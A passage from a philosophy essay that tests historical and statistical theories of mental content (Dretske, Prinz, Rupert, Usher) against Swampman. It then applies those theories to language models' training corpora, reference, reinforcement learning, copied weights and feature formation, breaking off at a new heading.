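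The rule also excludes too little. Artiga and Sebastián point out that the light reaching the retina isn't part of the nervous system, so light is still a candidate, as are face-looking things. Eliasmith notes that a representation of a dog hardly depends on any particular photon, since the photon is gone once the retina has absorbed it. A more plausible rival is the whole set of photons that have bounced off a dog and are about to reach the retina. He gives three reasons for preferring the dog even if the representation depends on this set just as much. First, the dog is a simpler candidate. Second, the representation also depends on how dogs sound, smell and feel, and the dog is the common source of all these stimuli. Third, people use the representation to ascribe properties such as being vicious, and a set of photons can't be vicious.

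The first two reasons could at most break a tie between the dog and the best pattern of stimulation, and the averaging proof shows that the pattern may do strictly better on forward probability. The appeal to a common source also repeats Dretske's problem, because we would need to know why a representation is about the source of its triggers and not about the triggers. The point about viciousness seems stronger, since it concerns what the person does with the representation. But it isn't about statistical dependence, and Eliasmith would have to explain how the person's use of R ascribes viciousness to something without relying on R's being about dogs.

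Artiga and Sebastián would appeal to functions. R may correlate best with a pattern on the retina and still have the function of representing dogs. They warn that this could leave information with little role in explaining content, since what R is about would regularly differ from what it correlates with best. Cao thinks it doesn't matter if information turns out to be unnecessary, as long as functions can explain content in naturalistic terms. That may be right if the aim is simply to explain content, but Rupert and Usher would have to give up the claim that comparing probabilities is enough to determine it.

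## How far the four theories depend on the past

Rupert and Usher both compare probabilities, but only Rupert takes his from a person's past success rates. Usher says that content depends mainly on how the person is disposed to categorise things. Past encounters are evidence of those dispositions, much as past throws are evidence that a die is loaded. Buckner groups all four theories as backward-looking, but the label doesn't obviously fit Usher's.

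| Theory | Past that fixes content | Do merely possible causes matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1981) | The learning period | Yes |
| Prinz | The moment when the concept formed | Yes |
| Rupert | The person's whole life so far | Not as he states the theory |
| Usher | None | Yes |

Artiga divides the theories differently, contrasting Prinz, who considers other possible worlds, with Dretske and Rupert, who rely on correlations in the actual world. This is right about Rupert, apart from the footnote in which Rupert leaves the question open. It is less clearly right about Dretske, as Dretske's thermometer example showed.

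### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature with no past, called Swampman. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turns it into a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles.

Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by his words and has no thoughts, because he never learned the words. He added that Swampman only needs time to acquire the right sort of history. Fodor, by contrast, held that Swampman thinks that water is wet, because water would cause his "water" thoughts in nearby possible worlds, according to the talk *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*.

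Suppose Swampman has R, the state that dogs would trigger in him just as they do in Davidson. Like Davidson's R, Swampman's can carry the information, in Dretske's sense, that there is a dog, because carrying information depends on laws and present conditions. But Swampman's R didn't develop during a learning period, so it has no content on Dretske's 1981 theory. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, counts Dretske among the philosophers who deny that Swampman's states have content.

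Swampman's concepts meet Prinz's covariation condition but not his incipient-cause condition. Artiga explains that Prinz introduced the covariation condition partly so that Swampman would have concepts. Swampman has the same inner structure as Davidson, so the same things would cause his concepts in nearby worlds. But nothing of the right sort caused those concepts to form, so they still lack content on Prinz's theory.

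On Prinz's theory, time may not help Swampman, though Davidson thought it would. If a concept's incipient cause is whatever caused it to form, the incipient cause of R was a bolt of lightning, and that can't change. Swampman could live with dogs for forty years without having a concept of them. Prinz could say that Swampman acquires a new concept when he first meets a dog, but Prinz would need a better reason than he had for the alligator and the crocodiles.

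Dogs have never caused any term in Swampman, so on Rupert's theory their success rate for R is 0 by stipulation. The same is true of every other kind of thing he hasn't met. R therefore has no extension until he starts to apply it to things around him, and his first few dogs may be too few to give dogs a significantly higher success rate than other kinds.

Like the heart, the oxygen that Swampman breathes helps to cause every term he tokens. If he has 20,000 thoughts before he meets a dog, and R occurs in 1,000 of them, oxygen has a success rate of 5% for R and dogs have a rate of 0. Read literally, Rupert's theory makes R refer to oxygen, along with anything else his brain needs. Rupert could reply that a stipulated 0 isn't a real rate and can't count as lower than another rate. But he relies on comparing a stipulated 0 with a real rate to keep XYZ out of the extension of our water terms.

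Only Usher's theory gives Swampman content from the start. As long as Swampman can identify water as well as we can, he means what we mean by "water". Usher says explicitly that merely possible causes count towards content. A drawback is that our own water concept also covers XYZ, because XYZ would trigger it just as reliably. Usher compares this to someone who can't tell beeches from elms and has one blended representation for both.

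He accepts this result and tries to make the usual verdict about Twin Earth seem less plausible. For all we know, he writes, water in Europe and America differs in some elementary particle that doesn't affect any of water's properties. He argues that, on a historical theory, Europeans and Americans would then have no content in common. This doesn't seem to follow. A historical theorist could say that a difference with no effects doesn't make two kinds of water, whereas H₂O and XYZ differ in their chemistry.

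### Usher's reply to Ryder

Usher discusses Swampman in a comment on Dan Ryder's theory of how the brain represents. In Ryder's model, SINBAD, cells in the cortex learn to respond to whatever makes certain properties occur together, such as a kind of animal. He adds that evolution gave this network the function of making predictions. If a cell predicts reliably only because it corresponds to kind K, then on his view it is supposed to represent K.

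Usher objects that the function of predicting doesn't help determine the cell's content. If its initial random connections had been different, the same cell could have come to correspond to another kind, L, and would have predicted just as well. So that function can't explain why the cell represents K and not L. Usher concludes that a statistical theory would suit SINBAD better and also comes closer to our intuitions about Swampman.

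His argument is aimed at functions that come from evolution, so it doesn't affect Dretske's and Prinz's theories, which appeal to learning. But Usher also describes an experiment in which Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, then retrained them to sort by a different feature (Usher's example is long legs). Some neurons that had responded to cats came to respond to long-legged animals. Usher says a historical theorist should probably hold that these neurons still represent cats, because their history links them mostly to cats, whereas on his own theory they now represent long-legged animals.

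The learning-history theories differ here. Dretske could count the retraining as a second learning period. If we ignore Rupert's restriction to natural kinds, his success rates would favour cats until the monkeys had done about as much retraining as training. On Prinz's theory, what the neuron now represents could depend on the first cat a monkey saw. If that cat had long legs, the first cause was a long-legged animal, and the neuron can now represent long-legged animals. If it had short legs, the neuron may now represent nothing, because cats in general no longer trigger it.

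A historical theorist could say that the latest encounters count most. Usher answers that this concedes the argument, since the only reason to favour the latest encounters is that they match what the neuron does now. That seems hasty, because a rule that gives more weight to recent encounters needn't mention present responses, and recent encounters could fail to match those responses. If the neuron's responses drifted while the monkey rested for a month, the monkey's latest training would still favour long legs.

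Usher's theory has its own difficulty with Swampman. Swampman's brain determines how he would respond to a dog or a fox in given conditions, and so determines the forward probabilities. But the backward probabilities in Usher's second condition also depend on how common dogs are, which his brain doesn't determine. Lalor imagines a Swampman who appears alone in a spaceship halfway between Earth and Twin Earth. Nothing about him settles which planet's contents to count. Usher therefore needs facts about Swampman's surroundings, though these could be facts about where he is now rather than where he has been.

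### Whether the past can explain behaviour

Many philosophers want a theory of content because they explain what people do by what they think. Swampman seems to show that the past has no place in such explanations:

1. What people do now depends on the present state of their bodies and on their present surroundings.
2. Davidson and Swampman have bodies in the same state, and we can put them in the same surroundings.
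3. So the difference between their pasts makes no difference to what they do.
4. If content depends on the past, Davidson's R is about dogs and Swampman's R isn't about anything.
5. So this difference in content makes no difference to what they do.

An earlier paper by Lalor, *It Is What You Think*, reports Colin McGinn's related argument that mental states produce behaviour through nerves and muscles, which need no way of responding to the distant things the states are about.

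The argument allows that the past affects behaviour. The dogs that the woman met as a child shaped her brain, which is partly why she whistles when she sees one now. But the past affects her only through the traces it has left, so we could cite the traces instead. This is awkward for Rupert in particular, because a success rate is a fact about a term's history, and he objects to theories like Godfrey-Smith's, which assign content from a term's history. He says that we should start from explanations of human capacities "as they now exist".

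Dretske can reply with his distinction between triggering and structuring causes. A dog makes the woman whistle because of certain connections in her brain, and her past explains why she has those connections. A duplicate made by lightning would whistle too, but lightning would explain its connections. A critic can accept that the woman's past explains her connections and still say that it explains how she became a person who whistles at dogs, not why she whistled this morning.

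Lalor defends the appeal to history by arguing that content needs a standard by which a state can be right or wrong. Suppose a clot blocks one of Lalor's arteries and, at that moment, lightning creates an exact duplicate of Lalor. Lalor's heart is failing at its function, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. The duplicate's organ has no such history, so it isn't for anything and nothing is wrong with it. By the same reasoning, the duplicate's thoughts couldn't be wrong.

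But Lalor thinks a very short history is enough to supply the standard. When Swampman waves at a fly and follows it with his eyes, feedback from the fly sustains the states that control his hand, and those states come to be about flies. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who ground content in evolution, disagree because they hold that a creature without evolved perception can't begin to learn.

Lalor's short history seems to bring back the disjunction problem. If a fox at dusk is the first animal to trigger Swampman's R, he will follow it with his eyes, and feedback from the fox will sustain R. R would then be about foxes, or at least not about dogs alone, and Swampman would have made no mistake.

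### Historical kinds

Teleosemantics is the view that content depends on biological functions, which most of its defenders explain by natural selection. According to *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, an informal survey of naturalistic philosophers found that Swampman was their most important reason for not adopting teleosemantics. Lalor reports that Millikan and David Papineau reply that their theory is empirical, so an intuition about an imaginary creature can't refute it. Similarly, someone who knew no chemistry would mistake XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks like water, for water.

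Peter Schulte objects that representation differs from water. Water behaves as it does because it is H₂O, but a history of selection doesn't explain what a brain state can do now, since Swampman's brain states can do the same things without that history.

Papineau answers that the nature of a kind has to explain why its features go together from one member to the next, not why each member has them. All copies of *Moby-Dick* contain the same words because they descend from one original, and no fact about the paper would explain this. Swallows and insect-eating bats both have acute senses and can swoop because natural selection shaped both to catch insects in flight. Papineau thinks representation is a kind like flying insect-eaters. In many separate lineages, animals have inner states that guide behaviour, respond to one object through varied stimuli, and change with learning. These features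 occur together because selection favoured them, so on his view a state without such a history isn't a representation.

This may answer Schulte, but it gives learning-history theorists little help. Papineau allows that histories of selection may add little to our understanding of how representation works today, which is close to the conclusion of the argument about behaviour. His reply also depends on Swampman being imaginary, but exact copies of trained neural networks already exist. The history he has in mind is mainly that of a species, which could make the woman's R a representation without making it about dogs. Usher finds the same gap in Ryder's theory, where evolution explains why a cell represents at all and something else determines what it represents.

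### The theories without their histories

Without the learning period, Dretske's 1981 theory would keep its definition of information but lose its account of error. His later theory would also lose the functions it relies on, unless he accepted something like Lalor's feedback.

Without the incipient-cause condition, Prinz would be left with covariation, which doesn't exclude look-alikes such as viceroys and XYZ. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* offers a compromise in which past use and present dispositions both count, but past use usually outweighs dispositions when they conflict. Swampman has no past use, so his dispositions settle what he means. Prinz could adopt this compromise by applying the incipient-cause condition only to concepts that a person has learned. But he would have to explain why past use, where it exists, should outweigh dispositions. The talk appeals to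 how we interpret each other, especially our wish to find people consistent over time. A naturalist can't use that reason, because interpreters already have thoughts with content.

Rupert would keep most of his theory, and in some ways it would improve. Instead of counting the foxes that have caused R, he could ask what share of foxes would cause it if they caused any term. If the woman would take one fox in five for a dog, she made a mistake at dusk even if that was the first fox she ever met. A term's extension would also change as soon as her dispositions did, rather than only after new encounters outweighed a thousand old ones. But Rupert would lose his answer to Twin Earth, since XYZ would trigger her water term as reliably as water does.

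He would also have to specify the conditions in which the possible encounters take place, since foxes would trigger R far more often if most of the encounters were at dusk. A person's actual past fixes both the encounters and their conditions. Without it, the theorist has to choose them, as Usher already does with his neutral context. Avoiding this choice may be the best reason for a statistical theorist to keep content dependent on the past, even though that leaves Swampman without content at first.

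## Whether a training corpus is an acquisition history

Nobody recorded which dogs the woman met as a child or when R occurred, but engineers who train a network can keep the whole training corpus and save copies of the network as it learns. A theorist who ties content to the past could therefore check a claim about a network in much more detail than a claim about a person. However, a language model trained only on text has no contact with dogs. It receives only sentences about them, which people write for many reasons besides having just seen a dog.

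### From a dog to a feature

Suppose the woman sees a dog in the yard and writes online, "The dog barked at the postman." Her sentence ends up in a training corpus, and a network that learns from the corpus comes to have a feature that responds to the word "dog" and to other text about dogs. We can call this feature N. The chain runs roughly as follows:

1. A dog stands in the yard.
2. It casts an image on the woman's retina.
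3. R occurs in her.
4. She writes the sentence.
5. A program divides the sentence into text units and turns each one into a list of numbers.
6. The numbers produce activity in the network, and the training program adjusts the weights. After a great many sentences, N has formed.

This makes the distality problem worse, because N could be about the dog, the retinal image, the writer's thought, the word or the numbers. The writer's thought is a new kind of candidate, since it already has content. It is also a good candidate, because in nearly every case somebody was thinking about dogs, even when no particular dog led to the text, as with "Dogs are mammals" or a fictional dog in a novel.

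The text also screens off everything that came before it, so given the exact text units the network received, whether there was ever a dog makes no difference to N. This was doubtful for the retina, because an animal has other senses, but text is this network's only input. The averaging proof therefore applies directly, and some pattern of text triggers N at least as reliably as dogs do.

| Theory | Link it favours | Reason |
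|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1981) | The text | Only the text accompanies N without exception |
| Prinz | No particular link | All the links were present when N formed |
| Rupert | The dog, if any | Words aren't natural kinds on his definition |
| Usher | The text, unless only objects are candidates | The text screens off the dog |

Rupert's theory handles this case best, because its restriction to natural kinds excludes most of the links between the dog and N as candidates for N's content. Human beings are a natural kind and help to cause every sentence in the corpus, but they also help to cause all the other features, so, like the heart, they have a low success rate for any one feature. As before, though, the links are excluded by the restriction rather than by the network's history.

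### Fiction and mistakes

For a signal to carry the information that there is a dog, Dretske requires that the probability of a dog, given the signal, be 1. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages that report a dog at some place and time, of which 700 come from people who saw one, 270 from novels and 30 from people who mistook some other animal for a dog. The probability of a dog given such a passage is then 0.7, so the passages don't carry the information that there was a dog, and N can't recover it from them.

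Dretske might answer that we should hold the channel conditions fixed, as we do when we ignore the chance that a voltmeter's spring has weakened. We would then assume that writers are sincere, accurate and not writing fiction. But weak springs are rare, and novels aren't a fault in the channel. Even if engineers left out all the fiction, the writers' mistakes would remain, and the network has no other contact with dogs that could reveal them.

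A corpus may still carry reliable information about the world in general. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the world shapes language, because what people write depends partly on how things are. They describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colour words. The model then did well at producing codes for other colour words, which suggests that it had learned something from text about how colours are related. Individual sentences need not be reliable for this to work, since errors about particular shades can cancel out.

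That helps with facts such as red being closer to orange than to green, but less with Dretske's definition, which concerns the information that a particular object has a certain property. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that a match in structure is enough for content, because it is trivially easy to find some mapping between any two sets.

Dretske's condition is easier to meet in a board game. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss Othello-GPT, a network that learned only from written records of Othello moves and came to represent the state of the board. A complete record of legal moves fixes the position, so the probability of that position given the record is 1. This holds even if somebody made the game up, because an invented game also has a definite position. This is close to the perfect learning period that Dretske wanted, but only because the rules connect the moves to the position,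 and nothing connects the word "dog" to dogs so tightly.

### The last step of training

Fodor complained that nothing marks the moment when a person stops learning. For a network, engineers can name the step at which the weights last changed. But most current models go through several kinds of training, one after another, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can learn from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights. We could still set an exact boundary by stipulating that the learning period ends with the last change to the weights.

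The exact boundary doesn't help Dretske much. Suppose a passage describes a fox without naming it, as something reddish that trotted past the bins and sniffed at the gate, and N occurs. On his account, this can be an error if it happens one step after training ends but not if it happens one step before, even though the network has hardly changed in between. The exact boundary removes Fodor's complaint about vagueness, but it also makes it obvious that the boundary has nothing to do with whether N represents the animal correctly.

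His fox argument, which relied on the claim that whatever triggers a representation after training would also have triggered it during training, is easier to test on a network. We can only guess whether the claim holds for a person, but engineers who saved a copy of the network just before the last training step can give that copy the passage about the bins and see whether N occurs. It almost certainly will, since one step changes the weights very little.

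Dretske can't reply here that conditions had got worse since the lessons, because the passage consists of the same text units whether it arrives during training or afterwards. He could point out that the corpus happened to contain no misleading passages of this sort, but his definition of information doesn't allow him to count only the encounters that took place.

### Prediction error as a teacher

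Dretske couldn't appeal to a human teacher's corrections, because they depend on what the teacher intends. A training program has no intentions and adjusts the weights by a fixed rule. The engineers had intentions when they wrote the program, but we can describe what it does without mentioning those intentions. So prediction error seems to provide the kind of correction Dretske needed.

The difficulty is that prediction error trains a network to predict what writers call a dog, whether or not the animal is one. Suppose someone writes, "I saw a dog by the bins last night," and the animal was a fox. A network that gives "fox" a high probability at that point will have a larger error than one that gives "dog" a high probability, so the training program pushes the network towards the writer's mistake.

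Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting the next text unit is a task within language. They call this the model's proximate function, and ask whether training also gives the model ultimate functions that concern the world. They think it may in the case of Othello, because the best way to predict the next move is to keep track of the board. The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions on content. A state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

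The Othello argument is harder to extend to dogs. Most people who write about dogs are right about them, so a network that tracks dogs will usually predict text about dogs well, and N may have survived training for that reason. But N would also have survived because it tracked what people say about dogs. When writers are wrong, tracking dogs and tracking what people say lead to different predictions, and training favours the latter. This difference doesn't arise in Othello as long as the records contain only legal moves.

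### Words that borrow their reference

Much of the published debate is about the words a model produces, not the features inside it. Words and features need different accounts, because a word can get its reference from earlier speakers, while a learning-history theory is meant to explain how anything inside a thinker first came to be about the world.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" could come about. In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, a student called Luke texts it after reading a single false sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. (Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic.) The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke has made a false claim about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel.

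Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference with Kripke's and Putnam's externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano through a chain of speakers. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can talk about elms by deferring to experts. So the fact that a model receives only strings of symbols doesn't show that its words fail to refer. The strings have histories, and Luke didn't need to know the history of "Peano" to use the name. Mandelkern and Linzen take the question to be whether a model belongs to a speech community, and they leave it open.

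They end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If he learns to converse, most of us would say that he can refer to Peano. The example is persuasive, but Izzy has a human brain, and we readily assume that he intends to say things. The example shows that reference doesn't require perceiving the thing referred to, but it doesn't settle what else reference requires.

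Other philosophers had already applied externalism to AI. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that our theories of meaning fit human beings too closely, and that we need more abstract versions before we can apply them to machines. Patrick Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) argues that language models can't understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks, but it distinguishes these models from chatbots. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Butlin thinks externalism does support the view that chatbots' words refer.

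Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a view that doesn't require the machine to have thoughts. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because it depends causally on the original page. They call this derivative reference. A program that printed words at random from a corpus would also produce words that refer, but its sentences would mean nothing, even if one happened to look sensible. They argue that a modern model's sentences have meaning because the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, and would presumably print gibberish if it had learned from gibberish.

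Whether a model's words refer is a separate question from whether N has content. A photocopier can print words that refer to Shakespeare, though nothing inside it represents him. Similarly, a model's words might refer to dogs even if N has no content. It also seems possible for N to be about dogs in a network that never prints anything.

Derivative reference also avoids the distality problem, but only by assuming that the woman's word "dog" already refers to dogs and not to her retinal images. A copy of her word then refers to dogs too. A theorist who explains what N is about in this way still has to explain why her word has a distal referent. That is acceptable if the aim is only to explain the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that they want to know whether a model's states are about things without an interpreter's help, and that it doesn't matter if people helped those states get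 that way. But then the corpus isn't playing the role that a child's encounters with dogs play for Dretske.

### Intentions and invented names

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words lack meaning because it has no intentions. In their example, "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sporting equipment. When a person says this, her intention determines which one it is about. If she means the animal, what she said is false even if everyone else can see a cricket bat stuck in the window. They conclude that nothing determines which one a model's sentence is about, and they deny that deference can replace intention.

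A chain of earlier speakers can't settle which meaning "bat" has on a given occasion either, because the word has been passed down with both, but N-like features might. A model presumably treats "bat" differently after a paragraph about caves than after one about cricket, and the state that makes the difference formed in response to one of the two uses. If such states have content, they could settle the meaning without being intentions. The claim about words would then depend on the claim about features, at least for ambiguous words.

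Mandelkern and Linzen think a speaker may need only a very thin intention to use the word for whatever it refers to in her community. Children have this intention without having any theory of reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even this intention.

*Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025), by Steffen Koch, uses Kripke's theory to argue that models' texts can refer. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch argues that a model inherits reference from its training data through a mechanism that sustains reference, at least for proper names and one further class of terms. A draft reply, *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025), objects that no intention to refer, even a remote one, lies behind a name that ChatGPT prints. The later *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* still denies that the model belongs to a chain of human communication, but holds that its designers'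 intentions can give its sentences meaning.

Lederman and Mahowald had raised a problem for that kind of answer. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's sentences meant anything. Pepp's account in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* doesn't appeal to designers. On her view, words can get meaning from the language they belong to, regardless of what their producer believes or intends, and a model's words get all their meaning this way.

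None of these views easily covers names that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for that person and give true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training corpus used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation may be that the model intends the name to refer to him, and they treat this as some evidence that models have intentions.

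A more modest explanation is that the surrounding words pick out Robespierre, and those words do have a history. If so, the invented name adds only a little to borrowed reference. A better test would be whether the model keeps using the name for Robespierre when the description fits two people or is partly wrong. Something other than the description would then have to determine whom the name refers to, and the obvious candidate would be a state inside the model.

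### Testimony without perception

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply a similar idea to features. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. A model's training text contains a vast amount of testimony, so its states might be about uranium in the same way.

People who learn about uranium from a book are only a limited parallel for a text-only model, because they already have thoughts about metals, rocks and danger, some of which trace back to things they have seen and touched. Rupert's theory also builds on a base of this kind, the few general terms that BT1 covers. A text-only model has no such base, because it learned about rocks by testimony too. In a later post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this complete dependence on other people a substantial difference from biological cases.

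Another answer is to do without a base of directly grounded concepts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. This is plausible for "prime number", but for "dog", Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are equally coherent, so something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world.

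Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that a model has the wrong kind of causal link to the world. A frog's fly detector stops responding when the fly is gone. Fires are among the remote causes of a model's weights, but the model's states don't change when a fire starts or goes out. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars. As the settlers' lives change, so does what their words mean to them, and "outside" soon suggests a lethal vacuum. The model still recommends a walk outside for fresh air.

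This doesn't count against learning-history theories in particular. On Dretske's 1981 theory, a concept acquired on Earth should keep its content on Mars, so the advice about fresh air is false there. The Martian case is a problem for Usher, though, for whom present surroundings matter. Many current systems can also search for new text, so they could find out about the Martian air without further training. Cojocariu's better point is that a frog's detector formed through contact with flies, whereas N formed through contact with sentences. A theorist who says that N is about dogs has to explain why this difference doesn't matter, and the comparison with uranium explains it only for thinkers who have perceived something.

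### Training on images

Many current models learn from images as well as text. A photograph gives the network a shorter causal chain than a sentence does, running from the dog through light, a camera and a grid of numbers to the feature. That chain need not include anyone's thoughts about dogs, so those thoughts are no longer a candidate for what the feature represents. A photograph also carries information in Dretske's sense more easily than a sentence does, as long as we can hold fixed that nobody painted the image or generated it with a program.

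Even so, images don't solve the distality problem. The numbers from the camera stand between the dog and the feature, just as the retinal image stands between the dog and R. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the point with an imaginary device, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person ever sees, hears, feels and does. A network trained on millions of these recordings to predict how one will continue would have far richer data than any language model, but it would still be predicting recordings.

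They draw the same conclusion about CLIP, a model whose training rewards it for matching images with the right captions. Nothing in this training, they think, would give its states a function concerning dogs. They therefore hold that images are not sufficient for content, and they also hold that images are not necessary.

Images might help in a way that they don't discuss. Suppose a feature responds both to photographs of dogs and to the word "dog". The photographs look nothing like the word, and what they share seems to be their connection to dogs. Dretske relied on the same kind of variety. But in CLIP's training, the photographs and the word are also connected by the captions people wrote. If people had captioned every picture of a fox "dog", the feature would have responded to foxes the same way. By contrast, the girl who sees a dog and hears it bark can connect the sight with the sound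 without anybody telling her that they go together.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training program adjusts a network according to rewards for what it does. Of the ways engineers train models, this is the closest to Dretske's 1988 account. The rat in the Skinner box already had a state that indicated the light, and food then gave that state a role in bar pressing. Similarly, a language model already has N from predicting text, and rewards then change what N makes the model do.

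For chatbots, the reward often depends on human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question by standards such as truthfulness, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the training program adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this supplies the missing connection to the world. On their view, an answer succeeds only if it is true, so the model acquires the function of producing true statements and misrepresents the world when it produces a false one.

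Cojocariu objects that the raters' connection to the world is their own, and that the model receives only a number from them. Fodor's objection to the teacher also applies, since raters who mistake a fox in a dim photograph for a dog will reward the answer "dog".

Lederman and Mahowald add that models trained without human feedback also produce text that seems meaningful, so the feedback can't be what makes the text meaningful. This is a good point about words, but it doesn't settle whether the models' features have content, because a photocopier's words are meaningful too.

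Some rewards don't depend on anyone's judgement. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2020 experiment in which Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a virtual room. The agent looked at unfamiliar objects, received a sentence such as "This is a dax" for each one, and then earned a reward if it followed an instruction to pick up the dax. Picking up the wrong object brought no reward, regardless of what anyone believed about it. The reward is much like the rat's food, and Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's states are about the virtual objects.

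A body isn't enough without such rewards. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction like "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model. Newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and the robot's own movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that some of these systems' inner states persist because they help the system choose actions that produce the right result. In Dretske's terms, success in the world is then one of the structuring causes of the system's behavior.

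Given this resemblance, the theory's old problems arise here too. Whenever the agent picks up the dax, a certain pattern is present in its visual input and the reward program is in a certain state. The agent's inner state indicates all of these, just as the rat's state indicated the light and both switches. Reinforcement learning can provide a standard of success that no teacher had to intend, but it doesn't determine which of the things that accompanied success the state is about.

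### Copied networks

Engineers can copy a trained network's weights to thousands of machines, and none of the copies has itself been trained. If content depends on history, we need to know whether the copies share the original's history.

Copied networks differ importantly from Swampman because they depend on an original. If N had come to respond to cats in the original network, the copy's N would respond to cats too. Lightning produced Swampman by chance, so he would have been the same if Davidson had never seen a dog. A photocopy also depends on its original, and judging by Lederman and Mahowald's faulty machine, it makes no difference whether anyone meant to make the copy. A program that happened to write the same weights at random would be a better match for Swampman.

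Dretske can let the copies inherit their content, because on his 1981 theory each instance of a structure gets its content from its type. For Prinz, however, if the first cause of the copied N was the copying program, then every feature in the copy has the same first cause, and none of them is about anything in the corpus. He could say that the copied N is the same concept as the original because both detect the same appearances. But Swampman's R detects the same appearances as Davidson's, so it would be the same concept too, and Swampman would have had thoughts about dogs from the start. To avoid this, Prinz would need to add that one concept must descend from the other.

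Applying Rupert's theory to copies of a model requires deciding which occasions to count. If a copy starts with an empty record, its features have no extensions until it has been running for a while. If all the copies share one record, what N refers to in one machine can change because of what another machine is reading. It seems best for each copy to inherit the record up to the moment of copying and then add only its own encounters. Those encounters would make little difference at first, since the inherited record is enormous. If engineers retrained a copy to use N for foxes, N could go on referring to dogs long after it had stopped responding to them.

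Usher's theory doesn't require the copies to inherit anything, because they have the same dispositions as the original. But his second condition depends on how common things are, so N could have content in a copy that answers questions for a vet and lack it in a copy that works for a fox sanctuary, even if the two files are identical.

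## What causes a network feature when it first forms

On Prinz's theory, a concept is about dogs only if a dog caused it to form. To apply this to N, the feature that responds to text about dogs, we need to find what caused N to form. Here we ask only which passage, if any, did so, and leave aside whether a passage about a dog is enough to connect N with dogs.

A child might form a concept in one encounter, but one input rarely changes a network much. Training starts from random weights, and each small adjustment reduces the average error over a batch of examples. In the simplest version, the weights after T steps are

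w_T = w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Here w₀ is the random start, η is a small number called the learning rate, and g₁, g₂ and so on are the average gradients for each batch. A gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest.

Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the training data in order, along with 154 copies of each model saved during training. Training takes 143,000 steps, and each step averages the gradient over a batch of about two million tokens. A 20-token sentence therefore makes up about one hundred-thousandth of its batch. It could still have a larger effect than that share suggests, because each gradient depends on the weights produced by earlier steps.

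### Candidates for the first cause

Artiga words Prinz's condition in two ways, as the first cause of the concept and as whatever originated its creation. If a child forms a concept on seeing a dog, the dog fits both descriptions, but in a network the two descriptions can apply to different things.

Suppose the first cause is the first input that activates N. That input can't have created N, because N must already exist to be activated. We could instead take the direction N occupies at the end of training and look for the first input that produced any activity along it. But almost every input produces some activity along almost every direction, so that input would probably be the first text in the corpus. If that text was a page of computer code, N's first cause would be something that doesn't reliably trigger N, and N would have no content.

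Another candidate is the batch in which N becomes detectable. Suppose researchers score N's strength from 0 to 1 and count it as present from 0.5, and the score rises by 0.001 at each step. The batch that takes it past 0.5 contributed no more than the batches before it, and a threshold of 0.4 would have selected a batch 100 steps earlier. Any batch of two million text units also very probably mentions foxes as well as dogs, along with most other things people write about. Prinz could exclude foxes from the content of the woman's R because no fox was there when R formed, but he could not exclude them from N's content for that reason. If passages about foxes also trigger N reliably, N means dog-or-fox.

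A third option is to look for the examples that most influenced N's formation. This seems more promising because it identifies what made a difference. But a passage about a fox might be influential because it taught the network not to activate N for foxes. Networks learn from contrasts as well as from positive examples. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Read Out* that each prediction pulls the output weights for the correct text unit towards the network's current state and pushes those for all other units away. If we counted every influential example, N could be partly about foxes because the network had learned to tell them from dogs. Prinz could count only the examples that activated N and strengthened it, but there may be many thousands of those, and it would no longer matter which came first.

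### When features appear

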